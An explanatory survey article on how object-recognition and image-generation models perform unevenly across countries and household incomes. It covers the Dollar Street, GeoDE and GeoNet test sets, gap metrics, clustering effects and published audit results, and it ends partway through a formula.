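# Geographic and income disparities in vision and image-generation models

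## Two kinds of disparity and the terms for measuring them

Computer vision models turn images into labels or descriptions, and text-to-image models turn written descriptions into images. Both work unevenly across the world. Models that recognise objects make more mistakes on photographs from poorer homes and from Africa and parts of Asia. Models that generate images tend to draw rich or Western settings when the prompt names no place. When the prompt does name a place, they often draw a narrow or poor version of it. Researchers study these disparities mostly through audits, in which they run models on a set of test photographs or prompts and compare the results across countries or income levels.

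In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested five commercial recognition services and one research model on photographs of household goods. For soap in a Nepali home with an income of $288 a month, all six returned "food" as their first label. Amazon's service also returned "burger", and Microsoft's returned "cheese". The labels were better but still imperfect for soap in a British home with an income of $1,890 a month. Microsoft's service returned "toilet" and "sink", and IBM's returned "gas tank" before "soap dispenser". In *GeoDiv*, Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked four image generators for pictures of cars in various countries. A dirt or gravel road appeared with 77% of the Nigerian cars, while a paved road appeared with 85% of the American ones.

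The systems missed the right answer for the soap. A recognition gap is the difference in a model's accuracy between groups of photographs sorted by region or household income. Measuring it requires someone to decide what the right answers are, which can be awkward. In the collection that DeVries and colleagues tested, some of the "refrigerators" from poorer homes are pots and pans used to cool things.

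Nigeria has dirt roads and motorways, so a picture of either is a fair response to "a photo of a car in Nigeria". Any fault lies in the whole set of pictures, which may lean on a stereotype, vary too little, or (where the prompt named no country) always show the same few countries. To call 77% too high, a critic needs something to compare it with, such as the actual share of unpaved roads in Nigeria or an even spread of road types. Basu and colleagues faced this choice when they scored wealth in *GeoDiv*. Their ideal was the full range of conditions, from poor to luxurious, rather than affluence for everyone. Another auditor could reasonably prefer the mix that exists in the country, and would then grade the same pictures differently.

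### How the models work

An ordinary classifier is a neural network with a fixed list of possible answers. Its developers start from photographs that people have labelled; the 2012 version of ImageNet, the best-known collection, has about 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories. The network converts a photograph's pixels into a list of numbers, called features, and uses these to compute a score for every category. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. During training, an algorithm compares the probabilities with the human label and adjusts the network's internal weights so that the correct category scores slightly higher next time, repeating this many times across the whole collection. The network therefore learns to recognise soap, for example, by whatever mixture of colour, shape and surroundings separated it from everything else in the training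 photographs, rather than by a definition. If those photographs mostly showed pump bottles beside washbasins, the network may well give a bare block of soap a higher score for cheese than for soap.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has no fixed list. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained two networks together on 400 million images and the texts that accompanied them online. One network converts an image into a vector (a list of numbers that can be read as a direction in space) and the other converts a text into a vector of the same length. At each training step the researchers took a batch of N = 32,768 pairs and adjusted both networks so that the N true pairs pointed in similar directions and the N² − N false pairings did not. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors,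 and for an image and a text this number is the CLIP score. CLIP can then sort photographs into categories without any training on that task, which is why researchers speak of zero-shot classification. The user writes each candidate label into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}.", computes the similarity $s_k$ between the image and each sentence k, and takes the highest. Softmax again gives the probabilities:

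$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ is a number set during training, and dividing similarities by it amplifies small differences between them. Radford and colleagues let this division multiply similarities by as much as 100. At that setting, a label with a similarity of 0.30 receives about 148 times the probability of one with 0.25. The wording of the sentence also affects accuracy. On ImageNet, the template alone raised it by 1.3 percentage points over the bare label. The words are in English, and Radford and colleagues gathered their pairs with 500,000 search terms, starting from every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. CLIP therefore compares a photograph from Nepal with the kinds of images that have tended to appear beside the word "soap" on the English-language web.

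A text-to-image model runs in the other direction. The design behind Stable Diffusion, an openly released family of generators, comes from Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. They first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers (the latent) and expands it again, because working on full-size pixels is slow. Next they added random noise to the latents of training images, in amounts from slight to overwhelming, and trained a further network to predict the noise. In symbols, training minimises

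$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

where ε is the noise, $z_t$ the latent after t steps of noising, $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's prediction and c(y) an encoding of the caption y. The caption enters through cross-attention, a mechanism that relates each part of the image to the words that bear on it. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts a portion of the predicted noise, repeats this many times with the user's prompt in place of the caption, and expands the result to full size. Different starting noise gives a different picture. A single prompt therefore stands for a whole distribution of pictures, and an auditor has to generate many of them before saying anything about a country.

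A generator's default is what it draws when the prompt doesn't specify the place or wealth of a scene, such as the kind of road it shows when asked for "a car". *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured defaults for social stereotypes in general, using a neutral prompt for each scene, one with the stereotypical attribute and one with its opposite. Qwen-Image, an open generator, drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation", and still drew men when the prompt asked for a woman mover. Across the benchmark, 52% of its images from neutral prompts showed the stereotype and 5% showed the opposite. These figures describe hard cases, because the benchmark kept only the 1,831 scenes, out of 4,705, in which Qwen-Image's neutral images already leaned towards the stereotype.

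Newer generators have the same problem. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 matched the neutral prompt in 99.6% of its images, against 77.9% for the older Stable Diffusion 3, but it averaged 3.49 on a stereotype scale from 0 to 5, compared with 3.22 for the older model. Following the prompt more closely evidently does little to reduce stereotypes in the details it leaves open. The benchmark reveals little about bias by nationality or socioeconomic status. The models that judged the images answered "neither" for more than 70% of neutral images in those categories, and they seldom detected the attribute even when the prompt named it. A low score there may only mean that a picture of a person rarely reveals either attribute. The geographic audits mostly use images of roads, houses and kitchens, which reveal more.

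### Distribution shift and the size of a gap

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is used on. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of such shifts, describes all data as a mixture of domains, such as regions of the world, whose proportions differ between training and use. The domains in use may be entirely new, or they may all appear in the training data but in different proportions, which the paper calls subpopulation shift. Geography usually falls somewhere between these two cases, because most countries appear in a large training set but many of them hardly appear.

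A model that identified land use from satellite images reached 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. The absolute gap is the difference, 22.5 percentage points. The relative gap is that difference divided by the higher accuracy, or about 41%. If the accuracies had been 95% and 72.5%, the absolute gap would be the same but the relative gap would be only 24%, so an audit that reports just one of them can mislead. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, here 32.8%. It is useful because an overall average depends on how many test images come from each group. With 95 American images for every 5 African ones, this model would average 54.2%, which would hide its low accuracy in Africa.

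A distribution shift does not always reduce a model's accuracy much. Koh and colleagues included a dataset in their benchmark only if the shift caused a substantial drop in accuracy, and they list several datasets that did not qualify, including one on recognising objects from cars in different locations. A country's absence from the training data is therefore a reason to test a model there, but it does not by itself show that the model performs worse there.

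The concept fits image generators less well. A generator that reproduced its training data perfectly would lose no accuracy in the ordinary sense, but if most of the houses in that data were American, it would draw mostly American houses. The mismatch is then between the training images and the world that users expect the pictures to represent.

### Income in comparable dollars

Audits by income need a measure of income that is comparable across countries. Economists convert incomes using purchasing power parity (PPP), the amount of local currency that buys what one US dollar buys in the United States. Market exchange rates understate what incomes can buy in poorer countries, where prices are generally lower. The World Bank's *International Comparison Program* calculates PPP rates from the prices of a common basket of goods and services, most recently across 176 economies. According to Our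 World in Data's *What are international dollars?* (2025), the adjustment raises 2023 output per person from $2,548 at market rates to $9,160 in India, and from $894 to $2,482 in Burkina Faso.

The Nepali soap comes from Dollar Street, a set of household photographs that record each home's country and monthly income. Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues explain in *The Dollar Street Dataset* that "income" there means consumption per adult in PPP dollars, including the value of rice that a family grows and eats. Gapminder, the Swedish foundation that made the collection, describes the calculation in *How the Household’s Incomes on Dollar Street are calculated*. The first adult counts as 1, each further adult as 0.5 and each child as 0.3, so two adults and a child divide their total by 1.8. A family of that size listed at $288 would consume about $518 a month in total. Gapminder also warns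 that the true figure could easily be 25% higher or lower, which puts the Nepali home anywhere from $216 to $360. An error of that size is too small to invalidate comparisons between the poorest and richest homes, but it may make comparisons between neighbouring income bands unreliable.

### Who is affected

DeVries and colleagues name image search, software that organises photo albums, and aids for people with impaired sight as the products through which recognition errors reach people. Blind users are in the worst position because they cannot check the label against the picture. The study scored photographs and did not follow users, so we can only infer how often such errors mislead people in practice.

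A person who prompts an image generator may notice nothing wrong with the result. For example, a teacher in Oslo who asks for a picture of a Nigerian street for a lesson gets a plausible one. If the picture is a stereotype, it harms Nigerians, who had no part in requesting it.

Later models can inherit both problems. Developers often filter training data with CLIP, keeping web images that score high against their captions. If CLIP gives a photograph a low score despite a correct caption, the filter removes it, and the next model trains on fewer photographs like it. Models trained on generated images also learn from the generator's defaults.

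### The first counts

The question of where training photographs were taken goes back to *No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017), by six researchers at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. They used text, context and web-address data to assign images in two standard training collections to countries. They could do this for roughly 2 million of the about 9 million images in Open Images, and for a smaller share of the 14 million in an older, fuller release of ImageNet.

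| Share of the images they could locate | Open Images | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| United States | more than 32% | about 45% |
| China | 1% | 1% |
| India | 2% | 2.1% |

Six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60% of the Open Images photographs whose location could be determined, and China and India, the two most populous countries, together supplied 3%. Shankar and colleagues caution that these photographs may not be typical of the rest of the dataset, but the sampling bias would have to be very large to explain China and India's small share.

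The much larger datasets that followed are also geographically skewed. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used place names in English captions to locate images for 20 common things, such as houses and flags, in three web-scale datasets. The United States, Britain and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the samples, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. These figures can't be compared with the earlier ones to show a trend, because the images were located by different methods.

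Shankar and colleagues also tested how the skew might affect classifiers. They asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web images that matched given labels and came from a community they belonged to. A classifier trained on ImageNet tended to label the bridegrooms in these images as chain mail, a kind of armour. The researchers mapped which parts of each picture most influenced the result, and the maps highlighted the face in every case they examined, so the clothing may not explain the error. In a second test, with web images from 15 countries, a classifier trained on Open Images gave American bridegrooms consistently high probabilities, while the probabilities for Ethiopian and Pakistani bridegrooms ranged from low to high. Some other categories showed little difference between countries.

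Skewed collections and uneven results occurred together, which suggests but does not prove that the first caused the second, because the experiment did not change the collections to see whether the results changed. Shankar and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness in the test images. The people in Hyderabad used web search, which relies partly on image classifiers, and the researchers used a classifier to pick out relevant pictures for the 15 countries. The photographs that classifiers handle worst were therefore the most likely to be missing from the test, and the true differences may have been larger than those measured.

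## Choosing photographs with known places and incomes

An audit should use photographs from known places, ideally ones that were not picked with a search engine or a classifier. The early tests used photographs picked in these ways. Dollar Street avoids this because a photographer goes into each home with a list of things to photograph.

### The making of Dollar Street

Anna Rosling Rönnlund had spent 15 years at Gapminder turning public statistics into charts, but felt that the charts didn't show what everyday life was like at different incomes. So for Gapminder's *Dollar Street*, she imagined the world as a single street with the poorest homes at one end and the richest at the other. According to Gapminder, she and her husband, Ola Rosling, documented the first homes in 1999, beginning with her mother's house in Sweden and a family in the Dominican Republic. Gapminder later recruited professional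 and volunteer photographers around the world. Each spends up to a day in a home, photographing everything from the toothbrushes to the family's favourite shoes.

Gaviria Rojas and colleagues report that Gapminder used demographic and health surveys to work out what sort of household the photographers should look for. The photographers then approached families directly, often with a local helper who also gathered the information on income. Families signed a consent form and received no money, only a token gift such as a family portrait. The sample is not random, because Dollar Street includes only families whom a photographer could reach and who let a stranger photograph their home, including the toilet. These families may differ from neighbours who would have refused.

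The income figures are based on what each family told the photographer, but Gapminder sometimes used the photographs to correct figures that looked wrong. For example, a family with a car cannot have a listed income below $240 a month. This is sensible for a teaching website but a slight problem for an audit, because where objects in the photographs helped to set the income, the labelling itself created some of the relation between income and appearance. Gapminder also expects larger errors at low incomes, where economic transactions are less formal, and an audit of poverty depends most on those homes.

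### Several collections with one name

Researchers who report results "on Dollar Street" may have used different sets of photographs. In 2019, DeVries and colleagues used photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries, keeping 117 of the 135 categories after dropping abstract ones such as "most loved item". Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors*, used 16,073 images from 289 homes, also in 54 countries. The version that the non-profit MLCommons released in 2022 has 38,479 images from 404 homes in 63 countries, with 289 topics. It omits homes whose consent forms did not meet newer privacy law, so it may lack some of the homes in the earlier versions. Humans in the Loop's *Diversity in AI* is another version, with more than 27,000 images from 50 countries and boxes drawn around the objects. The Dollar Street website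 has grown to 469 families in 67 countries, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory.

These differences can affect a study's conclusions. *STAMP* (2026), a paper on predicting how models will perform on unfamiliar data, compares high-income and low-income households in a 1,600-image version of Dollar Street, where monthly incomes run from $210 to $1,841. In the 2022 release, the poorest quarter of the photographs comes from homes with $195 or less and the richest quarter from homes with $2,001 or more (Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, *Bridging the Digital Divide*, 2023). Every home in the smaller version falls in the middle half of the larger one, so the homes *STAMP* treats as low-income are not especially poor by Dollar Street's standards.

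The number of images per country varies widely in the 2022 release. India has 4,704 images and Canada has 45, with a median of 407 per country. Colombia has 2,322, more than either China or the United States, and Somalia has 52. Asia accounts for 17,080 images, or 44% of the total. (The regional table in Gaviria Rojas and colleagues lists this number for America, but the country counts show that the two rows are swapped.) The release includes no homes from Australia. An average over all the images is therefore weighted towards India and does not represent the world's population.

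A photograph's label may also not match the object it shows. In a home where people clean their teeth with their fingers, the photograph labelled "toothbrush" may show a hand. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found such mismatches in an average of 38% of images per topic. This problem matters mostly when studying the causes of the recognition gap.

### GeoDE, GeoNet and newer test sets

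*GeoDE* has no income labels, but its pictures were more tightly controlled. Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid more than 4,500 people, recruited through the data company Appen, to photograph 40 kinds of object. The 61,940 images cost $1.08 each, or about $67,000 in all, and came in roughly equal numbers from Africa, the Americas, East Asia, Southeast Asia, West Asia and Europe. A contributor could submit up to three photographs per task, each of a different object of the requested kind. The object had to be well lit and unobstructed, and it had to fill at least a quarter of the picture.

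These rules make the scoring fairer because they leave little doubt about which object the label refers to. They also exclude much of what makes objects in everyday photographs hard to recognize. A blind person who points a phone at a dark, crowded shelf would probably get worse results than those measured on GeoDE.

For GeoDE, Ramaswamy and colleagues looked for objects whose appearance varies between regions. In one method, they trained a classifier on every region except one and noted the labels on which it did much worse in the omitted region. In another, they tested whether a classifier could predict the region from pictures with a given label. They then removed wild animals and merged related labels, so that temples, mosques and churches became "religious building". Choosing objects this way makes GeoDE good at detecting regional differences, but a gap on these 40 objects may overstate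 the gap on household goods in general.

Its geographic balance also has limits. Most images come from 19 target countries, which include neither India nor the United States, and none of its regions covers South Asia. The African images come mainly from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. Contributors needed a phone that could run Appen's app, whereas Dollar Street includes homes without internet access. When contributors sent too few photographs of stoves, the researchers redefined a stove as "any cooking surface either electric, gas, induction", which leaves out wood and charcoal fires. Because nobody recorded incomes, an auditor cannot tell whether the Nigerian photographs show rich or poor homes.

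Dollar Street's topics and GeoDE's classes leave out many objects that matter locally. Nwatu, Bai and colleagues listed the 100 rarest objects they identified in Dollar Street's photographs, including calabashes and earthen pots. Five of these are among Dollar Street's topics, and none are among GeoDE's 40 classes.

To cover a wider range of categories, Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker (2023) built *GeoNet* from images on the photo-sharing site Flickr that came with GPS coordinates. They sorted the images into two groups, the United States and Asia. The test images cover 205 kinds of scene (about 44,000 images) and 600 kinds of object (about 26,000), and people checked their labels. GPS records only where the camera was, so a tourist's picture of Kathmandu counts as an Asian photograph. The Asia group also combines countries as different as Japan and Nepal. Kalluri and colleagues kept only objects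 with at least 20 images from each group, which excludes objects found only in one, such as the bald eagle.

GeoNet also shows how the mix of categories can inflate a gap. Baseball stadiums are common in its American images and monasteries in its Asian ones. A classifier trained on American scenes was 20.1 percentage points less accurate on Asian scenes than on American ones. When Kalluri and colleagues evened out the mix of categories, the gap fell to 12.9 points. An auditor who compares two countries without checking that their photographs show similar numbers of stoves, beds and toilets may partly be measuring which objects are easier to classify.

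More recent benchmarks with information about place or wealth mostly test other abilities. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) tests whether language models can guess where a photograph was taken, and more than half of the 6,152 images in its main set are from Europe. *CityLens* (2025) tests how well models predict socioeconomic indicators from satellite and street-view images of 17 cities. *IndicFairFace* (2026) contains openly licensed photographs of Indian faces, balanced by geography. The *Culture Affordance Atlas* relabels Dollar Street's photographs by what each object is for, but adds no new homes. Researchers still use Gapminder's photographs when they need images of household objects from homes with known incomes.

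| Test set | Place and income | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street (2022 release) | Country and household income | Differences between rich and poor homes, with objects in their usual surroundings | Reliable accuracy for most single countries |
| GeoDE | Six regions, no income | Regional differences in clear, comparable pictures | Effects of income, or results for South Asia or the United States |
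| GeoNet | GPS, grouped as United States or Asia, no income | How well a model trained in one place works in the other | Effects of income, or differences within Asia |
| *From Pixels to Places* | Location, no income | Whether a model can guess where a photograph was taken | Whether it recognises objects there |
| *CityLens* | 17 cities, with socioeconomic indicators | Whether a model can judge an area's conditions from outside | Whether it recognises objects inside homes |

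### Where to draw the line between rich and poor

Countries have borders, but an auditor who wants to compare incomes has to decide where one group ends and the next begins. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues cut the photographs into four groups of about equal size, called quartiles. They tested seven ready-made classifiers and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the first five guesses. The average accuracies, from the poorest quartile to the richest, were 18.0%, 34.1%, 44.7% and 57.4%. The size of the gap depends heavily on which groups one compares:

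| Groups compared | Lower accuracy | Higher accuracy | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest and richest quartiles | 18.0% | 57.4% | 39.4 points | 69% |
| Poorer and richer halves | 26.1% | 51.1% | 25.0 points | 49% |
| The two middle quartiles | 34.1% | 44.7% | 10.6 points | 24% |

Every row uses the same models and photographs. The last row is roughly the comparison someone could make with a version of Dollar Street that only includes incomes from $210 to $1,841. If one paper reported a gap of 11 points and another reported 39, that difference alone would not show that models had improved.

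Another drawback of quartiles is that their boundaries depend on which homes are in the collection. Geometric ranges, in which each upper limit is double the one before ($100, $200, $400 and so on), stay the same from one version to the next. They also reflect that an extra $100 changes more in a home with $100 a month than in one with $5,000. But the groups can become very small. The top range in the 2022 release, from $12,800 to $25,600, has 117 images, and the average home supplies about 95, so one or two families may represent all the very rich. The bottom range has far more images, about 5,900, and Nwatu and colleagues estimate that it represents about 20% of the world's population.

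Goyal and colleagues sorted homes into three buckets by dividing the logarithm of income by 3 and rounding to the nearest whole number. With natural logarithms, the boundaries fall at about $90 and $1,800. The low bucket has 62 homes, the middle one 177 and the high one 50. The low bucket isolates severe poverty better than the bottom quartile does, but the middle one groups a family on $93 with one on $1,700. Income is also correlated with geography, so comparing the low and high buckets partly means comparing continents. Of the 62 poorest homes, 37 are in Africa and none are in Europe, while only three of the 50 richest are in Africa.

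In all these schemes, errors in the income figures put some homes in the wrong group, which usually makes the gap between groups look smaller than it is.

### Many photographs from few homes

Photographs from the same home tend to share a camera, a photographer, the light and the walls. If a model fails on one of them, it is more likely to fail on the others. Sixteen thousand photographs from 289 homes are therefore much less informative than sixteen thousand from as many separate homes. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect, the factor by which this clustering increases the variance of an average:

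$$D = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here m is the number of images per home, and ρ is the correlation between the model's success on one image and its success on another from the same home. In the version that Goyal and colleagues used, m is 16,073 / 289, or about 56. If ρ is 0.1, D is about 6.5, and the images carry as much information as 16,073 / 6.5, or roughly 2,500, independent ones.

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and the true value will vary between models. At 0.02, the same images would be equivalent to about 7,700 independent ones, and at 0.3 to only about 900. Taking more pictures in the same homes adds little, because at a correlation of 0.1 even an unlimited number of photographs from 289 homes would be equivalent to at most 289 / 0.1 = 2,890 independent ones. The 2022 release has 2.4 times as many images, but on the same assumption it carries only about 1.5 times as much information.

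Accuracy estimates for a single country are imprecise. With 289 homes in 54 countries, the average country has about five homes and 280 photographs. If a model recognises 70% of them, the 95% confidence interval is plus or minus 5 points by the usual formula for independent images. Allowing for the design effect widens it to plus or minus 14 points (56% to 84%). The true uncertainty is greater still, because five homes give only a rough idea of how much homes in that country differ. The margin of error for the difference between two such countries is about 19 points. DeVries and colleagues coloured a world map by each country's accuracy, and many of the differences between neighbouring countries on such a map could easily be due to chance. If Somalia's 52 images all come from one home, no statistical correction can separate the effect of the country from that of the family.

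Goyal and colleagues therefore did not report results for individual countries, because they considered the households in each too few for meaningful intervals. They computed accuracy within each home and then averaged over homes, so that a heavily photographed home counted no more than any other. The income groups contain enough homes to compare. For the 62 poorest homes, the same calculation gives a margin of about 4 points, far too small to account for a gap of 25 or 39 points.

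Clustering affects GeoDE less because its images come from so many people. An equal split among its 4,500 contributors would be about 14 photographs each. With the same correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 2.3, and the collection would be equivalent to about 27,000 independent images.

### Test photographs that models may already have seen

A test is less informative if the model has trained on the test images, a problem known as contamination. Dollar Street's photographs are on Gapminder's public website, and MLCommons' *Dollar Street* offers them for download under licences that allow commercial use. Hugging Face's *Dollar Street (test set)* is another public copy. GeoDE is also freely available. A developer who collects images from across the web could include either set by accident, and outsiders can rarely check because few developers publish their training data.

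Researchers also disagree about whether to train classifiers on Dollar Street. Goyal and colleagues say that a classifier should not be trained on it before being tested on it. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues recommend it for training as well as testing. They further trained ResNet, a standard classifier, on photographs from some of the homes and tested it on the others. Its accuracy averaged 75% and was about the same in every income quartile. An auditor who did not know about the extra training would conclude that this model had no income gap.

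That result came from homes the model had not seen, so it cannot be simple memorisation. The model may have learned what soap looks like in a poor home, which would help anywhere, or it may have learned the habits of Dollar Street's photographers and labellers, which would help only on this test. An experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues suggests that both happen. When they replaced most of a classifier's ImageNet training images with images from GeoDE, its accuracy on other GeoDE images rose from 66.9% to 87.8%, and the gap between Europe and Africa shrank from 7.2 to 3.3 percentage points. On Dollar Street, the same change raised accuracy only from 60% to 69%. Much of the improvement therefore seems specific to GeoDE, although the two tests also contain different objects. Training on a dataset's images may have a weaker effect when they are collected by a web crawl, since they often come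 without the dataset's labels.

An auditor can reduce the risk of contamination by testing on photographs newer than the model's training data. Gapminder continues to add homes to its website, so the latest ones could work for a while. If a model's income gap is small on the 2022 release but much larger on comparable new homes, contamination is a likely explanation.

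## Measuring the gap in object recognition

An auditor runs a model on a set of photographs and counts its mistakes by income or region. Several choices in this procedure probably account for some of the spread in published results. On Dollar Street, the reported gap between the poorest and richest homes ranges from about 10 percentage points to nearly 40.

### From labels to accuracies

ImageNet's categories don't match Dollar Street's labels, so researchers have to decide which categories count as correct for each label. Goyal and colleagues matched 108 Dollar Street labels to 94 ImageNet categories. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) uses some crude matches, such as "salt" with "salt shaker", "toys" with "toyshop" and "home" with "manufactured home". It also matches hand soap with "soap dispenser",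 so a model shown a bare block of soap is marked correct only if it answers "soap dispenser". Matches like these make the test harder on photos from homes that have the plainer version of an object.

Before running a model on the photographs, Richards and colleagues scaled each one to 256 pixels and kept the central 224-pixel square, which can cut off an object near the edge. The model returns a ranked list of labels. Top-one accuracy counts only the first label, while top-five accuracy gives credit if the right label is among the first five. Top-five accuracy suits household photographs because a picture of soap often also shows a sink and a towel, and the image doesn't show which of them the photographer meant.

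The next step is to average the results for each group. Goyal and colleagues noticed that some photographs appear in Dollar Street several times under different labels. They removed the duplicates, which left 15,222 images, and accepted any of a photograph's labels as correct. In symbols, their average over homes is:

$$A_g = \frac{1}{H_g}\sum_{h=1}^{H_g}\frac{1}{n_h}\sum_{i=1}^{n_h} c_{hi}$$

Here $A_g$ is the accuracy for group g, $H_g$ is the number of homes in the group, and $n_h$ is the number of photographs from home h. The term $c_{hi}$ is 1 if the model got photograph i right and 0 if it didn't.

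The absolute gap, the relative gap and the worst-group accuracy all follow from these group accuracies. So does the ratio of error rates, which divides the worse group's errors by the better group's:

$$R = \frac{1 - A_{\text{worse}}}{1 - A_{\text{better}}}$$

A ratio of 2 means the model makes twice as many mistakes per photograph in the worse group. When there are more than two groups, Richards and colleagues take the largest absolute difference between any pair. A small drawback is that this tends to exaggerate the difference, especially when each group contains few homes, because some groups score high or low by luck.

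### Six recognition systems in 2019

DeVries and colleagues tested the recognition services of Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM as they stood in February 2019. They also tested a sixth system, a ResNet-101 that was trained on a public image collection from the Chinese company Tencent and had 78.8% accuracy on ImageNet. The test used 20,455 Dollar Street photographs in 117 classes, from alcoholic drinks to wrist watches.

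The commercial services have their own vocabularies, so human annotators looked at each photograph, its Dollar Street label and the system's first five answers, and judged whether any of the answers matched the label. The researchers sorted the photographs by household income into bins of about 2,372 images each and averaged the accuracy of the six systems in each bin.

DeVries and colleagues found that accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for homes with monthly incomes below $50 than for those above $3,500. All six systems showed this pattern. The paper's introduction mistakenly describes the poorest homes as having a lower "error rate", which would reverse the finding. By country, average accuracy ranged from roughly 60% to 90%. Accuracy was about 15 points higher for the United States than for Somalia and Burkina Faso according to the results section, and 15 to 20 points higher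 according to the introduction. The exact difference is uncertain because the data include few homes from either African country. The researchers also tested Facebook's internal recognition system and found a similar geographic pattern. Looking only at homes in India, they found that accuracy still rose with income.

All the annotators lived in the United States. DeVries and colleagues checked whether this had biased the judgements and concluded that the effect was very small. The annotators were given the label, so they did not have to identify the object themselves, but they had to decide what counted as a match. For example, IBM's service returned "toiletry" for the British soap, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is close enough.

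The 10-point gap is much smaller than the 39 points that Gaviria Rojas and colleagues found between the poorest and richest quartiles, even though DeVries and colleagues compared more extreme incomes. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because annotators can accept any sensible word for an object, while a fixed list of categories excludes some of them. It can't be assumed to explain all of it, since the two studies also used different models. The 2019 result is probably closer to what users of those services would have experienced, since people read labels much as the annotators did.

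### CLIP's scores and searches

CLIP can work with Dollar Street's own labels, so it doesn't need a list of matches. In *Bridging the Digital Divide*, Nwatu and colleagues computed the CLIP score between each topic's photographs and a sentence naming the topic. They left out 19 subjective topics, such as "things I wish I had".

They also tested CLIP as a search engine. For a topic with N photographs, they ranked every image in the dataset by its similarity to the topic and took the top N. Recall is the share of the topic's photographs that made it into this list, with photographs of other things filling the remaining places.

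| Household income per month | Average CLIP score | Recall for "toilet paper" |
|---|---|---|
| $27 to $195 | 0.233 | 7.3% |
| $195 to $685 | 0.250 | 36.7% |
| $694 to $1,998 | 0.257 | 69.9% |
| $2,001 to $19,671 | 0.256 | 86.5% |

The average score rises from the poorest quartile to the third and then levels off. Across individual images, the score's correlation with income was moderate, at 0.35. The average differs by only 0.023 between the poorest and richest homes, but CLIP magnifies small differences when it turns similarities into probabilities. If the scores of all the competing labels stayed the same, a drop of 0.023 could make the correct label about ten times less likely relative to each of them. But the competing scores may fall too, and the ranking might then stay the same, so a CLIP score is only indirect evidence about accuracy.

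Two larger CLIP models showed the same pattern. Between the poorest and richest quartiles, the average rose from 0.259 to 0.295 in one and from 0.321 to 0.363 in the other. Those differences are bigger, but each model has its own scale, so they do not show that the larger models do worse on poor homes.

Across all topics, CLIP missed 86.5% of the photographs from the poorest quartile. Of the 199 topics with photographs from all four income groups, 137 showed a similar pattern of unequal recall. Recall for "toilet" and "wardrobe" was above 80% in the richest homes and below 15% in the poorest, a gap similar to the one for "toilet paper". Seven of the ten countries with the lowest recall were African countries with low average incomes. Most of the ten countries with the highest recall were rich, with Guatemala as the exception.

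The search test is strict because Dollar Street's topics overlap. If a search for "toilet" returns a picture labelled "bathroom", the test counts a miss even when the picture shows a toilet. This lowers recall in general, but it doesn't obviously explain why recall is so much lower for poor homes. CLIP can also succeed for the wrong reason. Nwatu and colleagues found fairly high scores for "get water" when a photograph only contained a lake or a puddle, because CLIP often responds to a single word in the label.

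### Whether better models narrow the gap

Richards and colleagues tested whether the gap closes by itself as models improve. They used 98 models, from older classifiers to CLIP models trained on two billion captioned images, and compared each model's accuracy on ImageNet with its top-one accuracy on Dollar Street and GeoDE.

Across the models, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet was associated with an extra 0.53 points on Dollar Street, compared with an average of 1.44 points on three other tests, which use sketches, artistic renditions and objects in unusual positions. As ImageNet accuracy rose, accuracy on Dollar Street's European photographs rose almost twice as fast as accuracy on its African ones, so the gap between them grew. Neither larger models nor larger training sets reduced this gap.

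Richards and colleagues write that the gap "more than tripled" between the least accurate models and the best, although they put it at nearly three times in their closing discussion. Both figures depend heavily on the weakest models. On Dollar Street, the ResNets had an average gap of 14.5 points and the best CLIP model had a gap of 17.0, about a sixth larger. A very weak model can have a small gap because it recognises little anywhere. If it scores 10% in Europe, its gap can't exceed 10 points.

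The ordinary classifiers also had to be scored using the list that equates soap with a soap dispenser, while CLIP could use Dollar Street's own labels, so the comparison between the ResNets and CLIP is less exact. The list also produced very low accuracies. One widely used classifier, a vision transformer, averaged 23.5% on Dollar Street, with a regional gap of 17.1 points. But CLIP had a large gap even without the list, so bad matches can't be the whole explanation.

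On GeoDE, by contrast, there was no clear trend across all 98 models, though the average gap was 5.0 points for the ResNets and 6.5 for the best CLIP model. A medium-sized version of Meta's DINOv2 had the smallest gap, 2.46 points, but its gap on Dollar Street was still substantial. Models may have difficulties with ordinary photographs of homes that don't show up on GeoDE's clear, well-lit pictures of single objects.

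*DataComp* (2023), which compares training sets for CLIP-style models, found a related pattern for income. Among the models it trained, those with higher average accuracy had a larger gap between the worst-performing income group and the rest on Dollar Street. Yet these models had a smaller gap than a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, so whether progress appears to widen or narrow the gap depends on which models are compared.

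The most recent study in this line is *STAMP*, from September 2026. It gives each of 27 ImageNet classifiers a score for how consistently it responds to different pictures of the same thing:

$$\text{STAMP} = 1 - \frac{SV}{AV}$$

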